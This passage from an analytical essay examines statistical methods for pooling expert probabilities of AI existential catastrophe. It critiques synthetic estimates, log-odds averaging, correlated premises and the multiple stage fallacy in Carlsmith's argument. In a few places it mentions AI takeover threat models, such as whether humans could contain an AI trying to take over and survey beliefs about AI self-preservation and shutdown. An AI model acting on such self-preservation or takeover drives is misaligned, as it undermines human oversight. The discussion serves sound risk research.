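| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| *Six premises multiplied* | *18.7%* | *29.6%* |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Apart from the two products, every figure in the table is an average of log-odds. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that he could calculate it. (As he admits, this means that an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.)

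He then drew 5,000 synthetic estimates. Their ordinary mean is about 9.6%, and averaging their log-odds gives the 1.6% in his summary. In the text of the essay, about 51% of the estimates are below 3%, including about 38% in the lowest category of risk. About 5% are 50% or higher.

Readers who discussed the essay quoted somewhat different figures, with 33.2% of the estimates below a risk of 1%, 13% between 3% and 7%, and 7.6% above 35%. The two sets of figures agree only if Bates's lowest category extends some way above 1%. If it stops at 1% and the readers' 33.2% is correct, adding the 13% that Bates puts between there and 3% brings the share below 3% to only 46%, and the claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3% no longer holds.

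Even if 51% is correct, it is a very small majority. Bates repeated the simulation with only the experts' answers, and again with the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, whose odds he had multiplied by 1.5 to fit the fund's question. In both cases only 35% to 40% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%. He counts these checks as support because they show the same lopsided shape, with many low estimates and a few very high ones. He seems right about the shape, but both checks contradict the headline claim of a majority. The result depends mostly on who answers the survey, so running more simulations wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

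### Does uncertainty lower the risk?

The essay is about parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in an argument whose structure you take as given. Bates argues that people overestimate the risk because they expect high and low draws to cancel out. Six premises at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If four draws are 60% and the fifth is 10%, the product is already 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% leaves it at 1.3%.

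Uncertainty about the premises' probabilities makes the typical product lower but leaves the average unchanged. Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. Each averages 60%, so ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying the averages gives 4.7%. Taking the uncertainty into account gives 64 equally likely combinations.

| Premises at 90% | Combinations | Product |
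|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% |

In 42 of the 64 combinations, the product is 2% or less. Yet the average over all 64 is still 4.7%, and the seven most dangerous combinations account for just over half of it. The general rule for two uncertain probabilities X and Y is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

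where E means the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. Synthetic estimates draw each premise independently, so the covariance is zero and the mean of the products equals the product of the means.

Bates's data are consistent with this. When a reader asked him to average the probabilities for each premise and multiply the averages, without simulation, he got 9.7%, almost the same as the simulated mean of 9.6%. The 18.7% figure is higher because it comes from averaging log-odds. For example, answers of 50% and 99% average to 74.5% in probabilities but to 91% in log-odds. Averaging log-odds raised the averages for the premises, because most of those answers were well above 50%, and lowered the average of the synthetic estimates, because most of them were well below 50%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from using log-odds at two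 different stages, and uncertainty about the premises does not lower the expected risk.

Uncertainty mattered for aliens because Sandberg and colleagues were asking a different kind of question, namely how likely the galaxy is to be empty. If the expected number of civilisations is N, that probability is about e^(−N), which is practically zero when N is 100 and close to one when N is tiny. In the simplified example, the average of N is 100 with or without uncertainty. But with uncertainty, N is sometimes tiny, which raises the average of e^(−N) from almost nothing to 21%.

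For AI, each synthetic estimate is already the probability of the event you care about, so the equivalent final step is to average the estimates, which gives 9.6%. Bates quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines God flipping a coin to create either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. A commenter replied with a coin that decides whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. In this case the mean is the right summary, because the risk before you see the coin is 18%.

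The same commenter pointed out that if there is a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the overall risk can't be 1.6%. Sevilla's exception for mutually exclusive assumptions also applies here, because if each synthetic estimate describes a different possible world, as Bates says, only one of them can be ours.

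Bates answered that both averages were defensible and that he only weakly preferred log-odds. But the difference mattered a lot for the contest. An employee of the FTX Foundation, commenting in a personal capacity, calculated that 9.65% was in line with the fund's existing estimates, so it would give the fund no reason to change them.

The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. At another reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question and reran the simulation, and the average of log-odds rose to about 7%. He conceded that he had overlooked this limitation, but he wasn't sure that dropping the answers was reasonable, because it assumes we know most of the premise probabilities to within a factor of ten.

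### When the same people doubt every premise

Synthetic estimates treat a person's answers as unrelated. One commenter's example shows how much this can matter. Suppose you trust Aida and Bjorn equally. Aida gives each of the six premises 10%, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives each premise 99%, so his overall probability is 94%.

- Averaging their overall probabilities gives 47%.
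- Averaging each premise first gives 54.5% six times over, which multiplies to 2.6%.
- Averaging the log-odds of their overall probabilities gives 0.4%.

The 2.6% is also the mean of all 64 synthetic estimates you can make from their answers. Most of these take two, three or four of the six answers from each person. Only one takes all six from Bjorn, although you gave him a 50% chance of being right. If his high answers all come from one view of how AI will develop, mixing them with Aida's makes little sense.

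Another reader suggested a simple test. If people's answers to the six questions were unrelated, multiplying each person's own answers would give almost the same results as multiplying answers mixed from different people. Bates did the calculation both ways and got quite different results.

| | Ordinary mean | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own premises multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
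| Premises from different people mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the mean. Most of the difference is due to positive covariance, as it was for the nine Carlsmith reviewers who answered every question. Skipped questions may account for a little of it.

Mixing changes the average of log-odds less because, for products near zero, log-odds are almost the same as logarithms of probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of these sums doesn't depend on who gave which answer. Mixing matters mainly for people like Bjorn, whose own products are close to 100%.

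Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest argument against his method. He published a table showing more correlations between the answers than chance would produce, most of them positive. They mainly involved the premise about alignment, and he thought they were too small to change his conclusion. He had also tried merging related premises until only four remained, which reduced the share of very low estimates somewhat but hardly changed the average of log-odds. He considered halving the result acceptable when the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

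One objection is that Bates should have looked for correlations between the logarithms of the probabilities, because the answers are multiplied together, so a fall from 50% to 5% matters as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. His counts of answers below 10% also suggest that the low answers cluster in the same people. Five people gave exactly one such answer, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, for a total of 19. If these were scattered at random over 42 people, you would expect about three people to have two or more, and probably nobody to have three. In fact five people had two or more, and three of those had at least three.

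Whether to mix different people's answers depends on why each person's answers are correlated. If cheerful people choose lower numbers whatever the question, mixing removes an error. But if they choose lower numbers because they expect AI to develop slowly enough for people to correct each mistake, those answers belong together, and mixing them with other people's creates combinations that nobody believes. The second explanation seems at least as likely for Carlsmith's reviewers, who had thought about the whole argument before they answered.

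The respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk are also hard to reconcile with the products of their own premise probabilities. The log-odds average of the direct estimates is 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% for the products. Bates says that his respondents were consistent, but he compares the 23.2% with the 18.7% from multiplying the averaged premises, which hides the difference. He could argue that people have poor intuitions about long chains of conditions and that the 2.3% corrects them. But respondents may instead have forgotten to assume the earlier steps when they answered the later ones, which would make the products too low.

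The simplest way to keep the distribution is to show each person's overall probability, which avoids all of these problems. Multiplying each reviewer's own premise probabilities puts four of the nine below 3%, two between 3% and 10%, and three above 10%. This shows how much they disagree while keeping each reviewer's argument intact. Nine points look rougher than a smooth curve from thousands of simulations, but the curve contains no more information about what experts think.

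### Probabilities of probabilities

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over probabilities. Critics object that it reduces to its mean as soon as you use it, just as the 3% and 33% in the commenter's coin example reduce to 18%.

The best-developed second-order version of Carlsmith's argument is an interactive model that members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built with a program called Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six premises or choose those of the reviewers. For each premise, the model represents uncertainty as a normal distribution over the log-odds:

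L ~ Normal(m, s²)

Here m is the log-odds of the median estimate, and s measures how widely the reviewers' log-odds vary. The program draws a value for each premise, converts it to a probability, multiplies the six probabilities and repeats this many times. With the reviewers' median for each premise, about 10% of the resulting distribution lies above a risk of 17%, and about 5% lies above 27%.

The MTAIR team also varied the uncertainty about each premise while keeping the medians at Carlsmith's original figures. With no uncertainty, the model gives his 5%. As the uncertainty grows, the median risk falls to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. The mean falls slightly only because the median of each premise is held fixed, and it doesn't fall if the means are held fixed instead. The team concludes that uncertainty about the premises only appears to make the world safer. If the argument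 listed conditions for survival instead of steps to catastrophe, the median risk would rise with uncertainty.

A sentence like "there is a 10% chance that the risk is above 17%" can mean several things. It may describe how a larger group of similar experts would answer, which is how the MTAIR team reads the reviewers' spread. It may also describe how far one person's probability might move if she learned more. The mean of the distribution must then equal her current probability, because if she expected evidence to lower it on average, she should already have lowered it.

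Answers from different people don't directly show how far any one person's belief might move. Suppose one respondent thinks our survival depends on the equivalent of a coin toss in 2040. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both say 50%, but research into how hard alignment is would change the second person's estimate a great deal and the first person's not at all. A survey of people like the first would give the same synthetic estimates as a survey of people like the second.

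Bates didn't let respondents enter a range or a distribution, and some told him that a single number misrepresented their views. His 38% is therefore the share of the combined answers that fall in the lowest category. It is a probability about the world only if the differences between respondents match the uncertainty each of them should have, and neither the survey nor the simulation shows that they do.

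### What it would be worth to know

Keeping the whole distribution can be useful even to someone who accepts that the probability of catastrophe is the mean. Bates compares the problem to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician called Smith wired some of the homes. A house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. The average might be around 10%, but no house has that risk, and the buyer's best choice depends on whether Smith wired the house.

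The value of information is how much you can expect your decision to improve if you learn something before making it. To put made-up costs on Bates's example, suppose Smith wired one house in five, so the average risk is 10.8%. A fire would cost you $200,000, and rewiring the house for $30,000 would reduce the risk to 1%. This example covers only the first year.

- If you leave the wiring alone, your expected loss is 10.8% of $200,000, or $21,600.
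- If you rewire, you pay $30,000 and still have an expected loss of $2,000, for a total of $32,000.
- If you first find out who wired the house, you rewire only if it was Smith. Your expected cost is 0.2 × $32,000 + 0.8 × $2,000 = $8,000.

Without more information, the better choice is to leave the wiring alone, so finding out about Smith is worth $13,600. If every house had a 10.8% risk instead, the same enquiry would be worth nothing, because you would leave the wiring alone whatever you heard. The average is the same in both cases, so you can't work out from it how much to pay for an inspection.

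Bates draws the same conclusion for AI. In a high-risk world, governments might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid disaster, while in a low-risk world they might treat AI roughly as they now treat natural pandemics. He therefore wants funders to spend much more to find out which world we live in, and he thinks the answer could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions.

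He compared the synthetic estimates below 3% with those above 35% to find the most useful question for research. The answers about incentives look similar in both groups, but those about whether AI could disempower humanity differ greatly, so he recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

Part of this result is arithmetic. A product of probabilities can't be higher than its smallest factor, so a synthetic estimate above 35% needs all six premises to be above 35%. The premises that best separate the two groups will therefore be those with the most low answers. Comparing the groups is a good way to find out which disagreements matter for the total, but it doesn't show that research could resolve them. For example, nobody knows of a record or an experiment that would settle whether people could contain a much more capable AI.

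The spread may also affect how much good safety work can do. Suppose a certain amount of work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a small fixed amount. If the risk before the work is p, the fall in probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the risk is 50% but only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. If you know the risk is 50%, the work does about 25 times as much good as if the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, although the mean is 50% in both cases.

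This calculation assumes that the work can't change which world we are in. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns you draw a ball from, and 1% of the balls are dangerous in the first urn and 99% in the second. If you can only remove a few dangerous balls, you can't do much good. But if you can influence the choice of urn, each percentage point of probability you shift to the safer urn lowers the risk by 0.98 points. In that case, a wide spread makes your work more valuable.

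For AI, it is often unclear which kind of uncertainty an answer describes. Suppose a quarter of experts say aligned systems will almost certainly not be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and three quarters say they almost certainly will be. They may disagree about a technical fact that nobody can change. Or they may disagree about who will be able to build AGI, which governments could influence. The optimists may expect only a few rich companies with large safety teams, and the pessimists anyone with a modest budget. Bates's survey can't distinguish these cases, because Bates asked people how likely each premise was but not what would make it true.

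## What the experts' disagreement consists of

Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%. How you should combine their answers depends on why they differ.

| Why the answers are 1% and 20% | Suitable method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The experts hold rival pictures of AI, equally likely to be right | Average the probabilities | 10.5% |
| Both started at 5% and then found separate evidence | Multiply the odds and correct for the starting point | 4.6% |
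| They read the same evidence, each with some random error | Average the log-odds (or take the median of a larger panel) | 4.8% |
| They had different events in mind | Keep the answers apart | 1% for one event, 20% for the other |
| One of them copied a third panel member | Count the copy and the original as one answer | The same as without the copy |

Not knowing which reason explains the experts' disagreement is a good argument for keeping the whole distribution, because each single-number summary is right for only one of those reasons.

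### Five reasons for different answers

If one of two rival pictures is right, the 10.5% follows from the law of total probability. You would expect people with rival pictures to disagree about many related questions, and to keep disagreeing after discussing the same facts.

With separate evidence, the combined odds are

o = o₁ × o₂ / o₀

where o₁ and o₂ are the experts' odds and o₀ is the odds they both started from. The result again depends heavily on the starting point. If both experts started at 20%, the answer is 1%, but if they started at 0.1%, it is 72%.

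Averaging also ignores what you can learn from agreement, a criticism that *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity* (2010) makes for physical measurements. If two laboratories independently get nearly the same result, you should be more confident than either laboratory is alone, but averaging their probability distributions leaves you about as uncertain as if you had only one result.

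Random error calls for a different treatment. If each expert's error is as likely to double the odds as to halve them, the errors tend to cancel when you average the log-odds. If a few experts make very large errors, the median is safer.

Differences in meaning are harder to detect, because experts may not notice that they have read a question differently. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about AI outperforming people at all jobs, the forecast was 120 years. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) describe the two questions as logically equivalent in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The survey respondents evidently pictured something different when they read about jobs instead of tasks.

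Pooling can give a wrong result if the experts mean different events. Suppose one expert says 5%, meaning catastrophe from misuse of AI, and another says 8%, meaning catastrophe from loss of control. The probability that at least one of these happens is between 8% (if misuse leads to catastrophe only when loss of control does too) and 13% (if the two never happen together). The average of the two estimates is 6.5%, which is below that whole range.

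Copying opinions creates agreement among experts. Suppose seven people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 30%, and the last four agree because they all took their figure from the same well-known essay.

| | All seven answers | Copies counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 3.5% |
| Average of probabilities | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| Average of log-odds | 10.7% | 4.4% |

The median changes most. It protects well against one person who exaggerates, but not against four people who read the same essay. Survey organisers rarely know who copied whom, though they could ask respondents where their numbers came from.

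### Testing the rules in simulated worlds

In August 2026 Tammet, Järv and Draheim of Tallinn University of Technology published *Every pooling rule has its world*, a detailed study of which rule fits which situation. They use "world" to mean a complete probability model of how two reports and the outcome come about. For each rule, they describe at least one world in which it gives exactly the right probability. Their standard example is a pair of reports of 30% and 80%.

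| World | Exact rule | Result for 30% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A question has two equally likely meanings, and each report is right for one of them | Average of probabilities | 55% |
| Two models see separate evidence, and both report log-odds twice as large as they should be | Average of log-odds | 57% |
| Two models start at 50%, see separate evidence and report correctly | Multiply the odds | 63% |
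| Two attempts at a task, where the weaker succeeds only if the stronger does; will at least one succeed? | The higher number | 80% |
| Two independent attempts at a task; will at least one succeed? | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 86% |

A question about "Cambridge", for example, has two meanings, because it could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. As an example of separate evidence, one model might be given a picture and the other the text that goes with it.

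In the world with doubled log-odds, averaging works because it halves each report, which removes the exaggeration, and then adds the two. Averaging log-odds is also exact if both experts read identical evidence correctly, but then they would give the same answer and there would be nothing to combine. The study has no world in which experts read the same evidence with independent random errors, although such errors are probably the most common reason for averaging log-odds on a panel like Carlsmith's.

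Tammet, Järv and Draheim derived the exact rules algebraically and checked them with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many random cases and counts how often the event happens. They ran between 100,000 and 400,000 rounds for each set-up, and the frequencies matched the formulas closely. This shows that the algebra is right, but not which set-up's assumptions fit real experts.

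A second set of simulations measured how much a gambler loses by using the wrong rule to pool probabilities. She bets at even odds and divides all her money between "yes" and "no" according to the pooled probability. Her money grows fastest if that probability is correct. The losses below are in bits per bet, and a loss of one bit leaves her with half as much money as a gambler who used the exact rule.

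| World | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible meanings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Separate evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

With a loss of 0.089 bits per bet, the gambler has 54% as much money after ten bets as she would have had with the exact rule, and about 1/478 as much after 100. Multiplying the odds when the question has two meanings is worse than ignoring both reports and always saying 50%, which loses 0.060 bits.

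Averaging log-odds when the average of the probabilities is correct loses only 0.002 bits in the table, but the loss can be much larger for AI risk, where many answers are close to zero. If the reports are 0.1% and 10%, as in Sevilla's example, the loss is 0.058 bits, more than twenty times as much.

A count of forecasts on the right side of 50% would miss all these losses, and simple algebra explains why. For two reports, the average of probabilities, the average of log-odds and the multiplied odds are all above 50% exactly when p₁ + p₂ is more than 1. For the multiplied odds, for example, the condition is

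p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and multiplying out the right-hand side turns this into p₁ + p₂ > 1. The three rules therefore always give the same yes-or-no answer, however far apart their probabilities are.

The differences matter when people act at a threshold other than 50%. Suppose a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 20%. In the world where experts had separate evidence, using an average instead of multiplying the odds raised the avoidable cost by about a tenth, from 0.165 to 0.182 of the loss per round. When the precaution cost half the loss, the rules did equally well.

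Most of the analysis covers only two sources, which seriously limits its use for a panel of twelve. With three experts, the average of the probabilities and the average of the log-odds can fall on opposite sides of 50%, which cannot happen with two. If the three experts say 99%, 30% and 15%, the average of the probabilities is 48%, but the average of the log-odds is equivalent to 66%.

Carlsmith's reviewers all read his report but also brought their own knowledge, so the closest case is probably one in which each source sees one shared piece of evidence and one of its own. For this case, Tammet, Järv and Draheim tried a range of weights for the two sources' log-odds. The best was 0.6 each, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds and extremizing by a factor of 1.2. This still lost 0.044 bits per bet, because the factor is fixed and the right correction depends on what the shared evidence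 was.

### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a survey of the beliefs behind high and low concern about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten people (9%) were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

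Participants rated how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers fell into two clusters.

- **AI as a controllable tool.** People who thought that catastrophic risks are overstated also tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, and that we can always turn them off.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

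The safety researchers gave the statement about turning AI off an average rating of 1.3, compared with 2.9 among academics and 2.7 in industry.

These clusters look like rival pictures of the world, which would favour averaging the probabilities, but Field suggests that they arise because many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

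If that were the main reason for the disagreement, the experts' differing views would be closer to separate pieces of evidence, and the experts who know more should get more weight. The survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the worry comes first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

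Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read and then asked for new ratings. Three passages warned about powerful technology, and one of these was by Aschenbrenner, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the small shift towards more concern could have been chance. If sceptics had only been missing the arguments, reading them should have narrowed the gap. This too suggests that the disagreement comes from rival pictures, though the test was weak because each passage took less than five minutes to read.

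Some answers suggest instead that the experts meant different things. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both. They may have compared the risk with the most alarming claims they had heard. When asked about the biggest misconception, one participant said the danger comes from slow harm to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than from rogue AI. Someone with that view could give a high probability of catastrophe while thinking Carlsmith's conclusion very unlikely.

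The survey measured agreement rather than probabilities, so it can't show how much of the spread in numerical estimates comes from each cause. Its results support the rival-pictures explanation more than the alternatives, but clusters like these could also form if people in each community learn their opinions from one another.

If rival pictures of AI divide the experts, you can average the log-odds within each camp, where the differences may be mostly error, and then average the resulting probabilities across camps. In a made-up panel, five experts see AI as a tool and give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, while three see it as an agent and give 20%, 40% and 70%. Averaging the log-odds within each camp gives 0.9% for the first and 42% for the second. Averaging those two figures, weighted by camp size, gives 16%. That is close to the 17% from averaging all eight probabilities,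 whereas averaging all eight log-odds gives 4%.

Once the experts are divided into two camps, the choice of rule within each camp hardly matters. The result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the worried camp. If that weight were 10% instead of three eighths, the combined estimate of the risk would be 5%. The number of people in each camp is a poor guide to the weight, because many people may have adopted their view from someone else.

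### When the experts forecast dates

The same problem arises when each expert gives a whole distribution over dates. Suppose two experts forecast when AGI will arrive, each with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution that has a standard deviation of five years. One distribution is centred on 2032 and the other on 2060.

You can combine them in two ways. If you average the probabilities, you choose a year x, look up the probability F that each expert gives to AGI by then, and take the mean:

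F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x)) / 2

If you average the quantiles, you choose a probability α, look up the year Q by which each expert thinks AGI has that probability of having arrived, and take the mean of the years:

Q(α) = (Q₁(α) + Q₂(α)) / 2

The first expert gives AGI a 73% chance of arriving by 2035 and the second gives it practically none, so the average of their probabilities is 36%. Averaging quantiles instead means averaging the years by which the two experts reach each probability. The second expert's year is always 28 years later than the first's, so the average is always 14 years later than the first's. The result is a normal distribution centred on 2046 with the same standard deviation of five years. Because 2035 is 2.2 standard deviations before 2046, the probability of AGI by then is only 1.4%.

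| AGI by | First expert | Second expert | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 73% | 0% | 36% | 1.4% |
| 2040 | 95% | 0% | 47% | 12% |
| 2046 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 79% |
| 2060 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 99.7% |

Both methods give a median of 2046, so reporting only the median would hide the difference between them. Averaging the quantiles puts 68% of the probability between 2041 and 2051, a period to which each expert gives less than 4%. Averaging the probabilities keeps two separate peaks. In *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, Kantor (2019) values such peaks because they avoid implying a false consensus.

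Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. In the example, averaging quantiles gives a standard deviation of 5 years, and averaging probabilities gives about 15. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better on professional economists' forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

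Other studies have found the opposite. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examines 49 studies in which experts gave distributions for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a standard statistical test against the true values would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate. If the individual experts are overconfident, a method that keeps the combined distribution narrow preserves their overconfidence.

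In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) report that the two methods were similarly accurate for wave heights and had mixed results for electricity prices. They propose a compromise between the methods and use past data to decide how close it should be to each. That is sensible for electricity prices, but nobody has such data for AGI.

So the choice of method again depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging quantiles makes sense if both experts are estimating the same date from much the same evidence and their errors go in different directions. Consistent with this, *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that averaging quantiles works better than the linear and logarithmic pools when the individual distributions have large biases.

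However, random error is a poor explanation for the gap between 2032 and 2060. If both experts were well calibrated and made independent errors with a standard deviation of five years, their central dates would be at least 28 years apart less than 0.01% of the time. At least one of them must be much too confident, so a combined standard deviation of five years is too small even if they share the same picture of AI. If their central dates were 2044 and 2048, averaging the quantiles would be much easier to defend.

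A gap of 28 years is more likely to come from conflicting views of what AGI requires. For example, one expert may think that today's methods will lead to AGI, while the other thinks it will take a breakthrough nobody has made yet. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and the safety researchers were more inclined to agree than the academics. If one of the two experts' views is right, AGI will probably arrive near 2032 or near 2060, not halfway between, and averaging the probabilities gives the correct 36% for 2035.

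Averaging quantiles also doesn't work when someone answers "never", since there is no year to average. Averaging probabilities still works, because "never" means 0% for every year. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at AI conferences in 2018, 15 of the 164 who finished gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away. The researchers took this to mean "never" and left those answers out of the analysis.

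Even without these answers, very late dates raised the mean considerably. Experts gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI systems that could together do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. The mean of those years was 34 years away, and the median was 10. A government deciding how soon it might have to act would reach very different conclusions from the two figures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' main forecasts, which used a median method, also put the 10% point about 10 years away.

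For an odd number of experts, the median is the same whether you take it across probabilities or across quantiles. If a third expert joins the first two with a distribution centred on 2040 and the same standard deviation, the median curve is hers, and the chance of AGI by 2035 is 16%. Averaging gives 29% across probabilities and 4% across quantiles.

The large surveys of AI researchers have changed how they combine answers. For the 2016 survey, Grace and her co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities year by year. Zhang and colleagues had planned to do the same with their 2019 survey but switched to taking the median of each curve parameter. Their reasons were that earlier research had found the median method more accurate, that it is simpler to compute, and that outliers affect it less.

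Those are good reasons if most of the spread is error. But if a minority expects AGI early because it understands how AI works differently, its view should raise the combined probability for the early years, and the median can leave out most of that increase. The steeper median curve that Zhang and colleagues obtained may therefore show more confidence about the date than the researchers' answers justify.

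## What happens if the argument has the wrong structure

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters all gave probabilities for the same six premises. If the list of premises is faulty, the fault affects everyone's answers, and no way of combining them will reveal it. Doubt about whether the argument has the right structure is called model uncertainty, and the pooling rules don't address it because they deal only with doubt about the probabilities.

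A little algebra shows why pooling can't help. Write expert i's answer in log-odds as

Lᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

where T is the answer the evidence supports, b is an error that the form of the question causes in everybody, and eᵢ is the expert's own error. If the experts' own errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging over a large panel removes them and leaves T + b. Adding more experts only brings the average closer to that wrong figure. The spread of the answers gives no warning either, because b shifts them all equally. If b is −0.7, for example, the questionnaire halves everybody's odds, and the panel looks exactly as united or divided as it would have without the error.

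### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

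This is the main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum. The supposed fallacy is to list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a moderate probability and multiply the probabilities together. The product is small for almost any outcome, including outcomes that later happen.

Silver may have been right that Trump's chances were poor at the start, but he forgot that a candidate who has passed four stages is probably a strong one. Suppose a candidate has a 5% chance of being unusually strong. An unusually strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and any other candidate has a 40% chance. The candidate's chance of passing the first stage is then 42.5%, but if he has passed five, his chance of passing the sixth is 78%. Multiplying the correct conditional probabilities for all six stages gives a 3.0% chance of winning, while using 42.5% for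 every stage gives 0.6%.

Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle, because each of his premise probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people can estimate probabilities this way. The market's 75% for Trump corresponded to something like 80% for one remaining stage and 90% for the other, and forecasters who have learned to fear overconfidence are reluctant to give probabilities that high. Yudkowsky calls the whole method "doomed" and advises against using it.

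Nate Soares, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, applied this criticism to the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If you split a claim into n steps and try to look reasonably uncertain about each, you will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these figures, so Soares worried that it mostly reflects the method. The coincidence is weak evidence for that, since Carlsmith argued for each premise separately and his answers ranged from 40% to 95%.

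Soares also tested himself. His probabilities for a version with three premises multiplied to 77%, which he thought was too low. When he quickly gave probabilities for all six premises, they multiplied to 69%, although he knew about the fallacy and was trying to avoid it.

### What must go right

The number of steps matters less than which outcome requires them all. Suppose a respondent gives the same probability to each of six steps.

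| Answer to each step | Risk if catastrophe requires all six | Risk if survival requires all six |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 70% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% | 46.9% |

The two columns would involve different lists of steps, so a respondent could give high answers to one list and low answers to the other without contradiction. But someone who answers 50% because she has little idea would probably do so for both lists, and her implied risk would then depend almost entirely on which list she received.

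Carlsmith's report has an appendix that rewords the argument positively, as a case for survival. Soares replied that this doesn't help, because on that version we survive if any one of several things goes right, and the 5% risk simply becomes a 95% chance of survival. He wanted to see a list of things that must all go right. His example was that to reach 2070 alive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares didn't endorse the numbers.)

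Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that humanity may not need all three. Some chance of survival remains if AI arrives within 20 years, for instance. This matters a great deal. If the chance of survival is 50% when at least one of the three is missing, the overall chance is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.50 = 61%

and the risk falls from 77.5% to 39%. A list of requirements for survival can therefore exaggerate the risk just as a list of requirements for catastrophe can understate it.

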